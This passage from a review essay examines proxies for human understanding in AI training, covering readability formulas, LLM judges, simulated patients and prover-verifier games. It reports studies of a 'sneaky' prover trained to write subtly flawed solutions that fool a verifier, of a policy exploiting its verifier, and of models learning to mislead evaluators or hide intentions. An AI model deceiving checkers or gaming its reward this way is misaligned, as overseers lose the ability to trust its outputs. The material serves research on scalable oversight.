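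The word properties that did better were length, frequency and surprisal. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is given the words before it:

surprisal = −log₂ p(word | preceding words).

A word has a surprisal of 1 bit if a language model gives it a probability of 1/2, and 10 bits if the probability is 1/1,024. Average surprisal was the best predictor overall, even though it came from a language model with only 70 million parameters. The best traditional formulas were Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau, probably because both correlate strongly with word length. This supports Wang and colleagues' decision to put most of the weight on words. The teachers' rewrites also support it. Their sentences were about four words shorter than the originals, but the number of sentences per paragraph hardly changed, because the teachers had trimmed sentences instead of splitting them, as a model trained on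 a formula can do.

However, surprisal may not be a safe reward, because repetitive text is highly predictable and a model could lower its average surprisal by repeating itself. Easier reading also does not guarantee better understanding. The eye-tracking paper cites several studies in which simplification made reading substantially easier for adult native speakers but barely changed their comprehension scores.

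### Language models as judges of readability

Human ratings are the other common standard, and LLM judges appear to do much better by it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* used 60 summaries of ten scientific papers. People had rated each summary from 1 to 5 for reading ease, and the study compared their average ratings with scores from eight formulas and five language models.

| Score | Correlation with human ratings |
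|---|---|
| Automated Readability Index | 0.10 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 0.16 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.29 |
| Coleman-Liau | 0.36 |
| Dale-Chall | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (weakest judge) | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (strongest judge) | 0.56 |

The Automated Readability Index (ARI), which Wang and colleagues first tried as a reward, is close to useless for predicting how readable people find a text. In one example of how formulas fail, most of them put a summary containing the term "acute respiratory distress syndrome" at college level or above. People rated it 4.05 out of 5 for readability, probably because it went on to explain the term as a very serious lung disease.

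The judges' lead is less certain than the table suggests. With 60 summaries, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.56 runs from about 0.36 to 0.71, so the best formulas might not be far behind. The researchers also tried three prompts on these same summaries and reported the best in their main results. Even if the correlation is 0.56, the judge's scores account for less than a third of the variation in the ratings.

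Averaging the ratings also hides differences between readers. In *Know Your Audience* (2024), August, Lo and colleagues ran three experiments on plain-language summaries, with about 200 people each. The simplest summaries generally worked best for people who knew little about the topic. People who knew more had a similar experience with all the versions, but skipped more of the simple ones, most often the section on the study's limitations. Education may matter in a similar way. In *Translating Legalese* (2023), people who had not attended college had the strongest preference for GPT-4's summaries of court opinions over expert-written ones. A single readability score can't reflect such differences unless the developer specifies the reader.

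Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) began a broader comparison in *Readability Reconsidered* by examining what people mean by readability. They used 897 explanations by GPT-4 that people had labeled as suitable for elementary school, high school or graduates. In a sample of 90, the most common reason for a label was word choice. But people also often mentioned two things that syllable counts don't measure: analogies and examples when they chose "elementary", and the topic's place in the school curriculum when they chose a higher level.

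The researchers then ranked 15 popular traditional measures and six model-based ones by how well they matched human labels on five sets of texts. The three LLM judges had average ranks between 2.4 and 3.2. The best traditional measure, a count of difficult words, averaged 8.6. Two of the five sets are weaker evidence because their labels record the level intended by a writer or set by a school curriculum, not how hard readers found the text.

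Learned metrics are not always better than formulas. The measure with the worst average rank, 21, was a small model that other researchers had trained to rate readability. Belem and colleagues suggest that it gave most texts the same rating because nearly all of them were clear and grammatical. A companion model trained to rate how much expertise a text requires came fourth.

Tied scores are a particular problem in training because the policy learns little from comparing two drafts with the same score. One of the LLM judges could give any score from 0 to 100, but 81% of its scores on a set of school science texts were one of three values. Although it still ranked texts fairly well overall, as a reward it would often give two drafts of the same text the same score.

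### Forty years of conference abstracts

LLM judges and readability formulas can contradict each other about an entire literature, which complicates the case for the judges. In *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) scored the abstracts of 24,772 papers published between 1987 and 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The average Flesch Reading Ease fell from about 24 to 13, and the other 14 formulas also showed the abstracts becoming harder to read. But readability ratings from six language models, using the prompts from *Evaluating the Evaluators*, were roughly flat until 2022 and then rose.

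Counting how many formulas and judges agree is a poor way to settle this, because they are not independent of one another. Most of the 15 formulas combine sentence length with some measure of word difficulty, so longer sentences and longer words will move nearly all of them together. The six judges are all language models that learned from overlapping kinds of text, so they may share preferences too.

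The spread of AI editing may explain both trends. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and researchers have since used AI widely to polish their writing. Rangarajan and Krishnan suspect that the judges overvalue the fluency of this writing and give too little weight to how hard its long sentences and dense terms are to read. If so, the judges favor a style that language models produce, which would be a serious flaw in a training signal. But the abstracts may also have become better organized and more clearly explained in ways that formulas can't detect. Both could be true if the sentences are harder to parse but the abstracts are easier to follow as a whole.

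Rangarajan and Krishnan didn't test human readers, so their data can't distinguish between these possibilities. The higher correlations in earlier studies don't either, because those studies used summaries and explanations written for general readers or students, mostly before AI polishing became common. A direct test would give abstracts from different years to readers with similar training and ask them what the researchers did and found.

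### Tests of comprehension

Few researchers ask readers such questions. Preferences are much easier to collect, and they can be quite one-sided. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, Im and Färber (2026) showed summaries of computer science papers to readers from other technical fields. In 73 of 92 comparisons, the readers said a version simplified by GPT-4o-mini was easier to understand than the original.

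Computer scientists then edited 47 of the simplified summaries to restore some of the precision. For example, an expert changed the model's "computer-based dictionary" back to "computational lexicon". The edited versions scored worse on Flesch-Kincaid, at grade 13.0 against 12.1, so training on that formula would reward a system for undoing the corrections. Im and Färber didn't ask the original readers to judge the edited versions, so it is unclear whether the corrections made the summaries harder to follow.

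By far the largest comprehension test is Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*. It is especially relevant because the researchers, at Google, had optimized their system against a proxy. They left the weights of their simplifier, Gemini 1.5 Flash, alone and improved its prompt. One Gemini model rated each simplified text for readability from 1 to 10, using instructions that the team had refined against human ratings of 129 pairs of texts. Another listed claims that the simplifier had lost, distorted or invented. The prompt's score was

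average readability − average error score,

where the error score gave more weight to serious mistakes, such as false statements. A third Gemini model kept rewriting the prompt to raise this score, and the team stopped after 824 rounds, when the improvements had leveled off.

They then recruited 4,563 people and gave each of them texts on a subject they had no background in. Some read the originals and others read the simplified versions, and all answered five-option multiple-choice questions. Among people who could see the text while answering, simplification raised accuracy from 44.3% to 48.2%. Accuracy rose by about the same amount among those who couldn't look back. The gain was largest for biomedical articles, at 14.6 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for finance and 3.5 for law.

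Accuracy rose by 38 points on one question about a lung disease. The simplified passage was longer than the original because it explained terms such as emphysema and fibrosis. A reward for brevity would have discouraged these explanations.

Perceived understanding improved more widely than test scores. On a five-point scale, people's confidence in their answers rose by 0.24 and their rating of how easy the task was by 0.33. Confidence rose significantly in five of the six subjects, including biology and literature, for which Guidroz and colleagues do not report notable gains in accuracy. They conclude that increased confidence is a poor proxy for increased comprehension. A developer who tested only confidence would expect simplification to help in subjects where it may do little.

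The experiment is good evidence that the finished system helps people, at least with difficult medical texts. It doesn't show that optimizing the prompt caused the improvement, because it compared the system's simplifications only with the original texts, not with simplifications from the first version of the prompt. An ordinary request to simplify might have produced much of the gain. The participants were paid survey-takers with no particular interest in the material, which probably lowered accuracy in every group.

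Ratings and test scores diverged in different ways in two smaller studies, both on health research. In Guo and colleagues' study, 150 readers rated AI and human summaries about equally but scored higher on multiple-choice questions after reading the human ones. When they wrote down what they remembered, there was no significant difference between the two. The readers saw six kinds of AI summary, for which the model was told to emphasize qualities such as simplicity or coherence. The summaries meant to be especially simple received the lowest ratings for simplicity.

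Chan and colleagues had 50 people read three expert-written summaries and then three that a model had personalized after a chat with the reader. Average comprehension rose from 9.03 to 9.83, and average ratings rose on all nine scales, including simplicity. Yet the people who gave higher ratings did not score better on comprehension, with all correlations between −0.08 and 0.08. With 50 people, the study could have missed a modest correlation. Some people may also be generous raters, which would weaken the correlation without making their ratings meaningless. Personalization may not explain the whole gain in comprehension, because everyone read the expert-written summaries first and the chat itself may have taught readers something.

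Guo and colleagues also tested whether ten automatic measures predicted comprehension, using only the responses that passed their quality checks. Only QAEval, which uses a question-answering model to check a summary's content, was a statistically significant predictor. It predicted test scores about as well as readers' own ratings of simplicity did. SARI, the basis of the Catalan system's reward, had a slightly negative correlation with comprehension that was indistinguishable from zero. LENS, a metric that learns from human ratings of simplified text, did no better than chance. QAEval's link to comprehension was weak, and the researchers did not train a model on it. But the result suggests that a proxy based on answering questions about a text may track comprehension more closely than one that scores the text's style.

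## Simulated patients and what real patients understand

A simulated patient can read a medical text and answer questions about it, so it should come closer to measuring comprehension than a readability formula does. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used such a formula in *The Biased Oracle* to judge explanations of diagnoses. In *DischargeSim* (2025), a benchmark for conversations at the end of a hospital stay, one model plays the doctor and another the patient. The score depends partly on how well the simulated patient does on a comprehension exam.

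If a simulator wrongly predicts that patients will understand their discharge instructions, some may go home unable to follow them. *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* links poor communication at discharge to medication errors and readmissions. The study also shows that such letters can be tested on people. Among 341 adults recruited online, the median comprehension score was 4 for those who read a letter written by GPT-4 to be accessible and 2 for those who read a conventional letter.

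### Discharge notes

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, gave the same four hospital discharge notes to AI personas and to 99 adult members of the public from an online panel. The researchers asked the adults to imagine being the patient. Each adult read three notes and could consult the text while answering. They answered eight questions about each note's content, such as whether they knew the diagnosis or the names of all the medications, and two about how clear or difficult the note seemed. Four models answered the same questions ten times under each persona, such as a 25-year-old man with a low level of education.

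The study measured confusion mainly through the answers "I don't know" and "Not provided". Those two answers made up between 54% and 87% of human responses to questions about basic facts in three of the notes, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's personas almost always answered that they had found the information. A hospital that relied on Sonnet would have approved notes in which most readers could not find basic facts.

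But "Not provided" may sometimes have been the right answer, since Ma and colleagues describe some of the information as absent, indirect or ambiguous. The model may have found details that people overlooked, or reported details that weren't there. Either would make it a bad proxy, but only the first would mean that it read too well to imitate a patient. Agreement with people also varied widely between models. On the questions with these answer options, Claude Opus 4.6's most common answer matched the most common human answer 83% of the time, compared with 24% for Sonnet. Ma and colleagues conclude that all four models overestimated how easily patients could find information, but their detailed evidence comes from Sonnet, the worst of the four on these questions.

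The largest mismatch may be an artifact of the scoring. One question asked which symptoms should prompt a call to the doctor and allowed several answers. Sonnet always chose "all of the above", while people's choices were split almost equally among fever (34%), chest pain (33%) and shortness of breath (32%). Those are the shares one would expect if nearly everyone ticked all three, which is close to Sonnet's answer. The scoring puts the two answers four steps apart because one is option E and the other is option A.

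The evidence that personas do worse at imitating less educated people is weak. Ma and colleagues compared 48 people without a college degree with 50 who had one, but did not measure health literacy, the ability to find and use health information. On the factual questions, all four models' most common answers were closer to those of the more educated group, but only by 0.03 to 0.19 of a step on the answer scale. With 32 questions, 0.03 is about one step on one question. When the researchers compared the full spread of answers, two of the four models matched the less educated group better.

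Sonnet's clarity ratings show a larger gap and, surprisingly, its personas overestimated how hard the notes would seem to less educated people. On average, its most common ratings were 1.63 steps from those of less educated people and 0.75 steps from those of more educated people. Two random halves of the less educated group differed by only 0.38 steps. Less educated people most often called three of the four notes "very clear", while Sonnet chose lower ratings when playing them. There were only eight rating questions, and GPT-5.2 did slightly better with the less educated group, so this may be a stereotype particular to Sonnet.

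Sonnet's personas therefore found more facts than people did, but rated the notes as less clear. Less educated readers tended to call some notes very clear, yet in at least two of these, most readers reported missing some basic fact. A developer could wrongly approve a note by trusting the simulator's factual answers, or wrongly reject one by trusting its ratings.

Such results can also change with the analysis. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reported 97% accuracy for male personas and 44% for female ones in *Simulating the Patient's Perspective*, the version submitted for review. The published article reports only small differences by gender, with no consistent direction.

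### Asking a chatbot for medical advice

A patient who consults a chatbot has to describe the problem and understand the reply. Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues tested both in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a randomized trial that appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes the scenarios, which doctors wrote. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to name the likely condition and decide what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or going to the emergency department.

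The trial had 1,298 participants in the UK. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any method they liked, such as a search engine. According to the publisher's press release, Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, the models on their own identified the condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. The models were mediocre at choosing the right action even on their own. The larger drop when people used them was in identifying conditions, at least 60 points.

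Bean and colleagues also had language models play the participants. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that these simulated users did better than the real ones and did not accurately reflect how people behaved. A company that tested its chatbot only on simulated patients would have overestimated how well real patients would do with it.

The researchers read 30 of the human conversations and found that people often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* report, attributes about half the mistakes to users. One participant reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour but didn't say where they were or how often they came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion when the right answer was gallstones. Two other participants shared a scenario with a bad headache,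 a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The one who wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever was told to go to the emergency room. The other mentioned neither fact, and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room.

A sudden onset is a warning sign of bleeding around the brain, but someone who doesn't know that won't realize it is worth mentioning. People also missed correct answers. In an account for Gavi, the vaccine alliance, the researchers write that chatbots frequently mentioned the relevant diagnosis, but participants did not always notice it or remember it at the end.

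The participants were acting out invented cases, and people may describe their own pain better than a stranger's. The chatbots are also several generations old. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that its newer models ask follow-up questions about six times as often, which should recover some of the missing details. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to current chatbots. The finding about simulated users depends less on the chatbots' age, because real and simulated users used the same ones. Newer simulators might behave differently, though.

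### Playing someone who knows less

The simulated users probably did better because the model has medical knowledge. A model playing the man with the headache can recognize that sudden onset matters and mention it without being asked. It can also answer a doctor's question precisely and pick the right diagnosis from a list of five. The trial doesn't rule out other explanations, such as patience or a perfect memory of the scenario. Separating these would require varying the simulator's medical knowledge and comparing each version with real patients.

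Experiments outside medicine make the explanation more plausible. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" Is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) used reading tests that 2,359 Norwegian pupils had taken, answering 69% of the questions correctly. Six models told to answer as a typical pupil, who "may not always answer correctly", scored between 96% and 99%. More capable models generally scored higher and so were worse imitations. Random guessing scored only 38%, but the distribution of its scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's was.

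A model playing a character can also use information the character lacks, even when it has correctly worked out what the character knows. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) wrote 480 scenes containing something the character couldn't hear or understand. Eleven open-weight models used the hidden content about 70 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, although most could correctly state what the character had perceived. Five of six proprietary models rarely did this. Giving the model only what the character could observe prevented the error entirely.

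That remedy works for facts in a scenario, such as the diagnosis, which a developer can leave out of the simulator's prompt. It doesn't remove the medical knowledge in the model's weights that makes a symptom seem important. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes how models struggle to "unknow" things. It suggests having a supervisor model estimate the probability that a person with a given background knows a fact, then accepting, with that probability, answers that use the fact. The researchers were still exploring this idea.

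Balog and Bakken instead limited how much the simulator could take from the text. One step extracted a small number of statements, and a second answered using only those, much as Soós and colleagues' simulated news reader answered from notes. The limit brought the scores significantly closer to the pupils'. It might also help simulate patients reading discharge notes, since patients forget or overlook things, but it wouldn't remove the medical knowledge the model already has.

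Developers can tell the simulator to be vague in conversations. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) had simulated patients give less detail about a symptom's location, character, duration, onset, and what makes it better or worse. Clinicians found these patients more realistic than the original simulator's. But a clinician can find a transcript realistic even if real patients would have omitted different details. Someone who doesn't know that sudden onset matters will omit it more often than a detail that seems frightening, and a general instruction to be vague doesn't reproduce that difference.

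### Patients who are too much alike

Even a simulator with the right average level of knowledge could fail if all its patients were alike. *The Average Patient* (2026) used 17 models to measure how alike simulated patients are in their psychiatric symptoms. Its main example is the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that rates nine symptoms from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). Two people can both score 15 even if one sleeps badly and has lost interest in everything while the other feels worthless and can't concentrate. The researchers therefore compared simulated and real respondents with the same total score, so that any difference was in which symptoms made up the total.

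Across eight questionnaires, the simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real people. At PHQ-9 totals of 15 to 24, real respondents answered "not at all" to 10–15% of items, while simulated patients did so for at most 4.5%. The models gave their patients nearly every symptom, each at a middling level.

The researchers explain this with an information budget. For a persona Π and answers X₁ to X_K,

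H(X) ≤ I(Π; X) + Σ H(X_k | Π).

H is entropy, a measure of variety in bits, and I is the information the answers carry about the persona. A persona that names one of four severities carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Any further variety must come from randomness in the individual answers, but models answer each item almost the same way every time. If "moderate depression" produces a 2 on all nine items, the total is 18, although the moderate range is 10 to 14. The models' actual median total was 17.

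People also find it hard to imitate an illness, but they do it better than the models. In one of the human samples, students pretended to have an injury for money. They answered "not at all" about 90% as often as injured students with the same total scores, while no model playing an injured student did so more than 37% as often.

Giving the model a real person's symptom profile to put into words restored half to two thirds of the variation in interviews. It also made an AI interviewer appear more accurate. The interviewer placed about half of these simulated patients in the right severity range, compared with a quarter of those given only a severity level. These experiments concern which symptoms patients report. Nobody has measured in the same way whether simulated patients misunderstand instructions in as many different ways as real ones do.

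### If a developer trained against the simulator

All of these studies measure how simulated patients differ from people. None trains a model against the simulator, so what follows is inference.

Suppose a consultation succeeds when the patient supplies the key facts, the chatbot then names the right condition, and the patient picks it out of the reply. With invented probabilities of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6 for these steps with real patients, the success rate is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 38%. A simulated patient that knows medicine might do each of the patient's two steps 95% of the time, which would raise the success rate to 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 81%.

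Training that raises the chatbot's diagnostic accuracy from 0.9 to 0.99 lifts the success rate to 89% for simulated patients but only to 42% for real ones. Writing replies that real patients can use 90% of the time, up from 60%, would raise their success rate to 57%. The reward would hardly change, though, because the simulated patient already understands nearly everything. A developer should therefore expect the simulated score to rise considerably and real patients to gain much less.

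Real patients could also end up worse off if a chatbot learns habits that exploit the simulator. If simulated patients volunteer every important detail, follow-up questions don't increase the reward, and a reward that favors short conversations would train the chatbot to stop asking them. If simulated patients with depression have nearly every symptom, the chatbot can do well by assuming symptoms it never asked about.

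Some developers already guard against the first problem. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulator that generates health conversations for a medical model. The simulator varies how much lay users disclose in their first message, and the assistant has to ask for missing information at randomly chosen points.

The closest practical case is *SIM-UT* (2026), in which developers used simulated users to test medical triage chatbots for Kenya, South Africa and India. They fixed unsafe behavior by adding rules to the prompt and changing how the system routed requests. They based the personas on real conversations and had local teams check them, but they still consider live monitoring necessary because real conversations are longer and more varied than simulated ones.

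## Small models standing in for people who check mathematics

In mathematics, unlike in the studies of simulated patients, researchers have trained a model against a stand-in for the reader and then tested the results on people. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a small language model instead of a person to judge whether worked solutions were correct. They aimed for legibility, measured by how well readers could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Mathematics suits this kind of experiment because a program can compare each final answer with the known one, so the researchers always knew when a reader had accepted an incorrect solution.

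### Training for correct answers alone

The usual way to improve a model at mathematics is RL that rewards the right final answer. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this first, on grade-school word problems, using models from the GPT-4 family. Their starting model had learned from human-written derivations and wrote in a similar style. Training made it much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later the solutions became largely unintelligible, though they still ended with the right answer. The reward depended only on that answer, so training did nothing to keep the rest readable.

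Contractors then judged solutions from the starting model and from two later points in training, with 45 seconds per solution. They could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones, but were slower and less accurate with the trained model's. In its summary, OpenAI reports nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. The decline was worst on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where a human check is most useful.

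### Completeness and soundness

The remedy adapts the prover-verifier game from *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). In this game, a prover supplies an answer with supporting evidence, and a weaker verifier decides whether to accept it. The early experiments used simple yes-or-no tasks. Kirchner and colleagues applied the game to written solutions and gave the prover two roles. A helpful prover earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a sneaky prover earns them for incorrect ones that it accepts. The same network plays both roles, with different instructions for each. In the sneaky role, it is told to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer.

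The game aims for two properties:

- **Completeness:** the helpful prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier accepts every one of its solutions.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same type could write.

Let c(x, z) be 1 if solution z gives the right answer to problem x and 0 otherwise, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. Completeness requires c(x, h(x)) = v(x, h(x)) = 1 for the helpful prover h and every x. Soundness requires v(x, s(x)) = 0 whenever c(x, s(x)) = 0, for every prover s of that type.

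A useful verifier must be sound, meaning it never accepts an incorrect solution, and must also accept every correct one. Rejecting everything or accepting everything would meet only one of these requirements. When a verifier meets both, its acceptance shows that a solution is correct. Kirchner and colleagues proved that in an idealized game, where the verifier commits to a strategy and the provers make their best response, the equilibria are exactly the outcomes that meet both requirements. The proof assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions. The result isn't guaranteed for real networks, so in practice the researchers looked for high accuracy and few accepted mistakes.

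The sneaky role guards against private codes like those the speakers in the picture games developed with jointly trained listeners. If a meaningless phrase raised the verifier's score, the sneaky prover could put it in wrong solutions, and the next verifier would learn to ignore it. The verifier is also trained on known answers, so it isn't rewarded for agreeing with the prover.

### One round of training

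The researchers divided the training problems in half, one half for the verifier and the other for the prover. Each round then went as follows:

1. They collected solutions to the verifier's problems, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. In the first round these came from the starting model, and in later rounds some came from earlier provers.
2. They trained a new verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
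3. They trained a new prover on the other problems, assigning it the helpful or sneaky role at random and keeping the verifier fixed.
4. They stopped when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, and used the new solutions to train the next verifier.

For a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, the verifier's loss is

−log σ(V(correct) − V(incorrect)),

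where V is its raw score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). If the correct solution scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. A further term keeps the scores centered near zero.

The prover's reward depends on how far a solution scores above the average for that problem and role. The table gives the rewards for solutions that score 0.8 above that average and for those that don't beat it.

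| Solution | Helpful role | Sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 0.8 above average | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Incorrect, 0.8 above average | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Any solution at or below average | −1 | −1 |

The last row looks odd because a helpful prover loses more for a correct but unconvincing solution than for this convincing mistake. Kirchner and colleagues put convincingness first because the more obvious reward worked worse. That reward gave the verifier's score to any solution that fitted the prover's role and a flat penalty to any that didn't. Under it, the two roles soon developed different styles, so a verifier could probably separate correct from incorrect solutions by style without learning to check the mathematics. A tiny classifier could tell the roles apart throughout training. With the reward in the table, the classifier told them apart easily in the first round but did no better than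 chance in the last.

Every round started from the same models, and only the verifier's training data changed. Improvements from one round to the next therefore came from what the verifier learned from earlier provers. The sneaky prover needed more and more training to find convincing mistakes, and the mistakes became subtler.

In a first-round example, John spends 45 minutes on one exam, twice as long on a second, and three hours in total on three exams. The sneaky solution adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours to 150 minutes, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. A solution from a later round calculates how much paint two roommates need for 1,150 square feet if a gallon covers 400. It gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so they buy four gallons instead of three and each pay $100 instead of $75. The other steps are fine, and a hurried reader could easily miss the error.

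### What happened with human checkers

For the main human test, Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 people and collected 15,983 judgments, more than 200 per person. Each person saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions in random order. The solutions came from the starting model, the model trained only for correctness, and the helpful prover at the end of each round. The time limit was again 45 seconds, with no scratch paper or calculator. Nobody worked for more than four hours or learned whether their judgments were right. The researchers excluded four people whose results were indistinguishable from guessing.

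People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds went on. This is good evidence of transfer, because people saw a balance of correct and incorrect solutions. If the later solutions had only sounded more persuasive, people would have accepted more of the wrong ones too, and their accuracy would not have risen.

By the last round, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as they had judged the starting model's. They must therefore have done worse after the first round and improved again in later rounds. The game made the model much more accurate while keeping its solutions about as easy to check as before training, whereas training for correctness alone made them harder to check.

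The rounds may not be exactly comparable. The researchers left out problems for which a prover's 128 sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, about a third in each round, so the remaining problems could differ from round to round. The program that marked solutions as correct checked only the final answer, although people were instructed to judge the whole solution. Someone who rightly rejected a solution because of a bad step could therefore be marked wrong if the final answer happened to be correct.

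The evidence about the sneaky prover is much weaker. The paper's abstract says that people became less accurate on sneaky solutions over the rounds, but the data come from an earlier pilot in which 10 people had a minute per solution. Over a month, they judged all the solutions from one round before moving to the next. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that learning or fatigue probably affected the results. Practice should have made people better at spotting errors, so it could have hidden part of a real decline in accuracy. Fatigue could have caused a decline even if the solutions had stayed equally easy to judge. GPT-4's ratings provide some separate evidence that the errors became subtler. The worst passage in each sneaky solution was still rated clearly flawed, but the average passage was rated more valid over the rounds.

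If the decline is real, the training that makes honest solutions checkable also produces a model that is good at deceiving people. The researchers suggest using that model's solutions to train other models to find errors. Training on predicted human approval can also produce a model that misleads evaluators, even when no one asks it for sneaky answers.

Even the main test covers a narrow part of understanding. Grade-school problems have short, fairly standard solutions, and people only had to choose "true" or "false" rather than locate the mistake, explain the method or solve a similar problem. The time limit was deliberately too short for some solutions, so part of the benefit may come from faster reading, and people with more time might gain less. It is also unclear whether the method would help an expert check a long proof, where the difficulty may be knowing which step to doubt.

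The study didn't compare the game with simpler remedies either, such as training for correctness and stopping before the solutions become unreadable. Kirchner and colleagues mention this possibility but say they know of no principled way to choose when to stop.

### Why the verifier has to be small, but not too small

The human test used a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, the computation used in its initial training. Training went similarly with verifiers up to about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a verifier at a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. One solution from these runs repeats a promise to "introduce some useful notations" and then gives a father's age in dollars.

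A verifier equal to the prover also failed. The prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust over the rounds.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very weak verifier may be incapable of checking the solutions, while a verifier very similar to the prover makes mistakes that the sneaky prover can easily predict. A strong verifier may also follow compressed or chaotic reasoning that a person could not, so training puts less pressure on the prover to spell out its steps. The researchers caution that better training settings might have produced better results at the extreme sizes. They also have less human evidence for these sizes, since their data on the equal-sized verifier come from the flawed pilot, and for the smallest verifier they show only sample solutions and accuracy curves.

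Giving the verifier a thousandth of the prover's compute probably won't be useful for every model. With a much larger prover, the same ratio would produce a much better verifier, while people's ability to check arithmetic would stay the same. A developer would have to test with people again to find the right verifier size.

### Rewarding convincingness alone

In another experiment, the prover had no assigned role and its reward was the verifier's score. This resembles ordinary training on a reward model, except that the researchers retrained the verifier between rounds. They call this method iterative Goodharting.

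In each round they trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. They then trained the next verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from throughout the run. The prover was clearly exploiting the verifier, which rewarded solutions that a simple check of the answer would have shown to be wrong.

Retraining made the verifier harder to fool. The collapse generally came later in each successive round, and larger verifiers, up to about a hundredth of the prover's compute, needed fewer rounds before they could go 8,000 training steps without one. Yet people's accuracy on the solutions did not change significantly over three rounds. This result also comes from the 10-person pilot, which could easily have missed an improvement. Still, the experiment gives no evidence that making a verifier harder to fool makes solutions easier for people to check.

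The two-role game also has a practical drawback, since it requires the correct answer to every training problem. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model trained on problems with known answers might still write legibly about problems without them, but they did not test this.

### The legibility tax

Training for legibility reduced accuracy in the earlier study. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60% for the prover from the game and 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap the legibility tax.

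Losing 20 points of accuracy to gain legibility can cancel out the benefit of better checking. A hypothetical reader correctly judges 70% of the more accurate model's solutions and 85% of the more legible model's, with the same rates for right and wrong solutions. The accurate model solves 80% of problems, so the reader accepts right answers on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of problems and wrong ones on 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. The legible model solves 60%, so the figures are 0.6 × 0.85 = 51% and 0.4 × 0.15 = 6%. About 90% of the accepted answers are right in both cases, but the legible model supplies fewer of them. The lost accuracy would be worth accepting if legibility improved checking more than this, or if readers needed to learn something from the solutions.

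Kirchner and colleagues thought their result might overstate the tax, because the model had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. They proposed letting one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and training a second to turn the result into a readable solution. This would also avoid training pressure on the first model's reasoning, which they worried could teach a model to hide its intentions.

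Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as a solver, only for correctness. They then kept the solver fixed and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier could check. The translator has to keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator, which is given the correct answer so that it can avoid using it, writes convincing solutions with wrong answers.

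The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the solver and translator together got 56.9%, so the tax almost disappeared. Kim and Lee's own version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%. That is a much larger loss than OpenAI's, so the comparison may overstate the translator's benefit. They also note that their ordinary prover wrote its proof without reasoning first, which could be another main cause of its low score.

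Kim and Lee did no human experiments. They say only that the translated solutions generally became shorter and more structured. The experiment therefore shows that translation preserved accuracy, but not that people could check the solutions any better.

Human tests are especially important here because the solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and the translator is meant to keep those wrong answers and write them up clearly. During training, its reward for a wrong answer falls as the verifier's score rises above average, which discourages the most convincing write-ups. In use, though, the translator has no information about which answers are wrong. If clearer writing makes people more trusting without exposing the mistakes, they could be worse off than if they had read the solver's messy original.

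### Measuring legibility with other models

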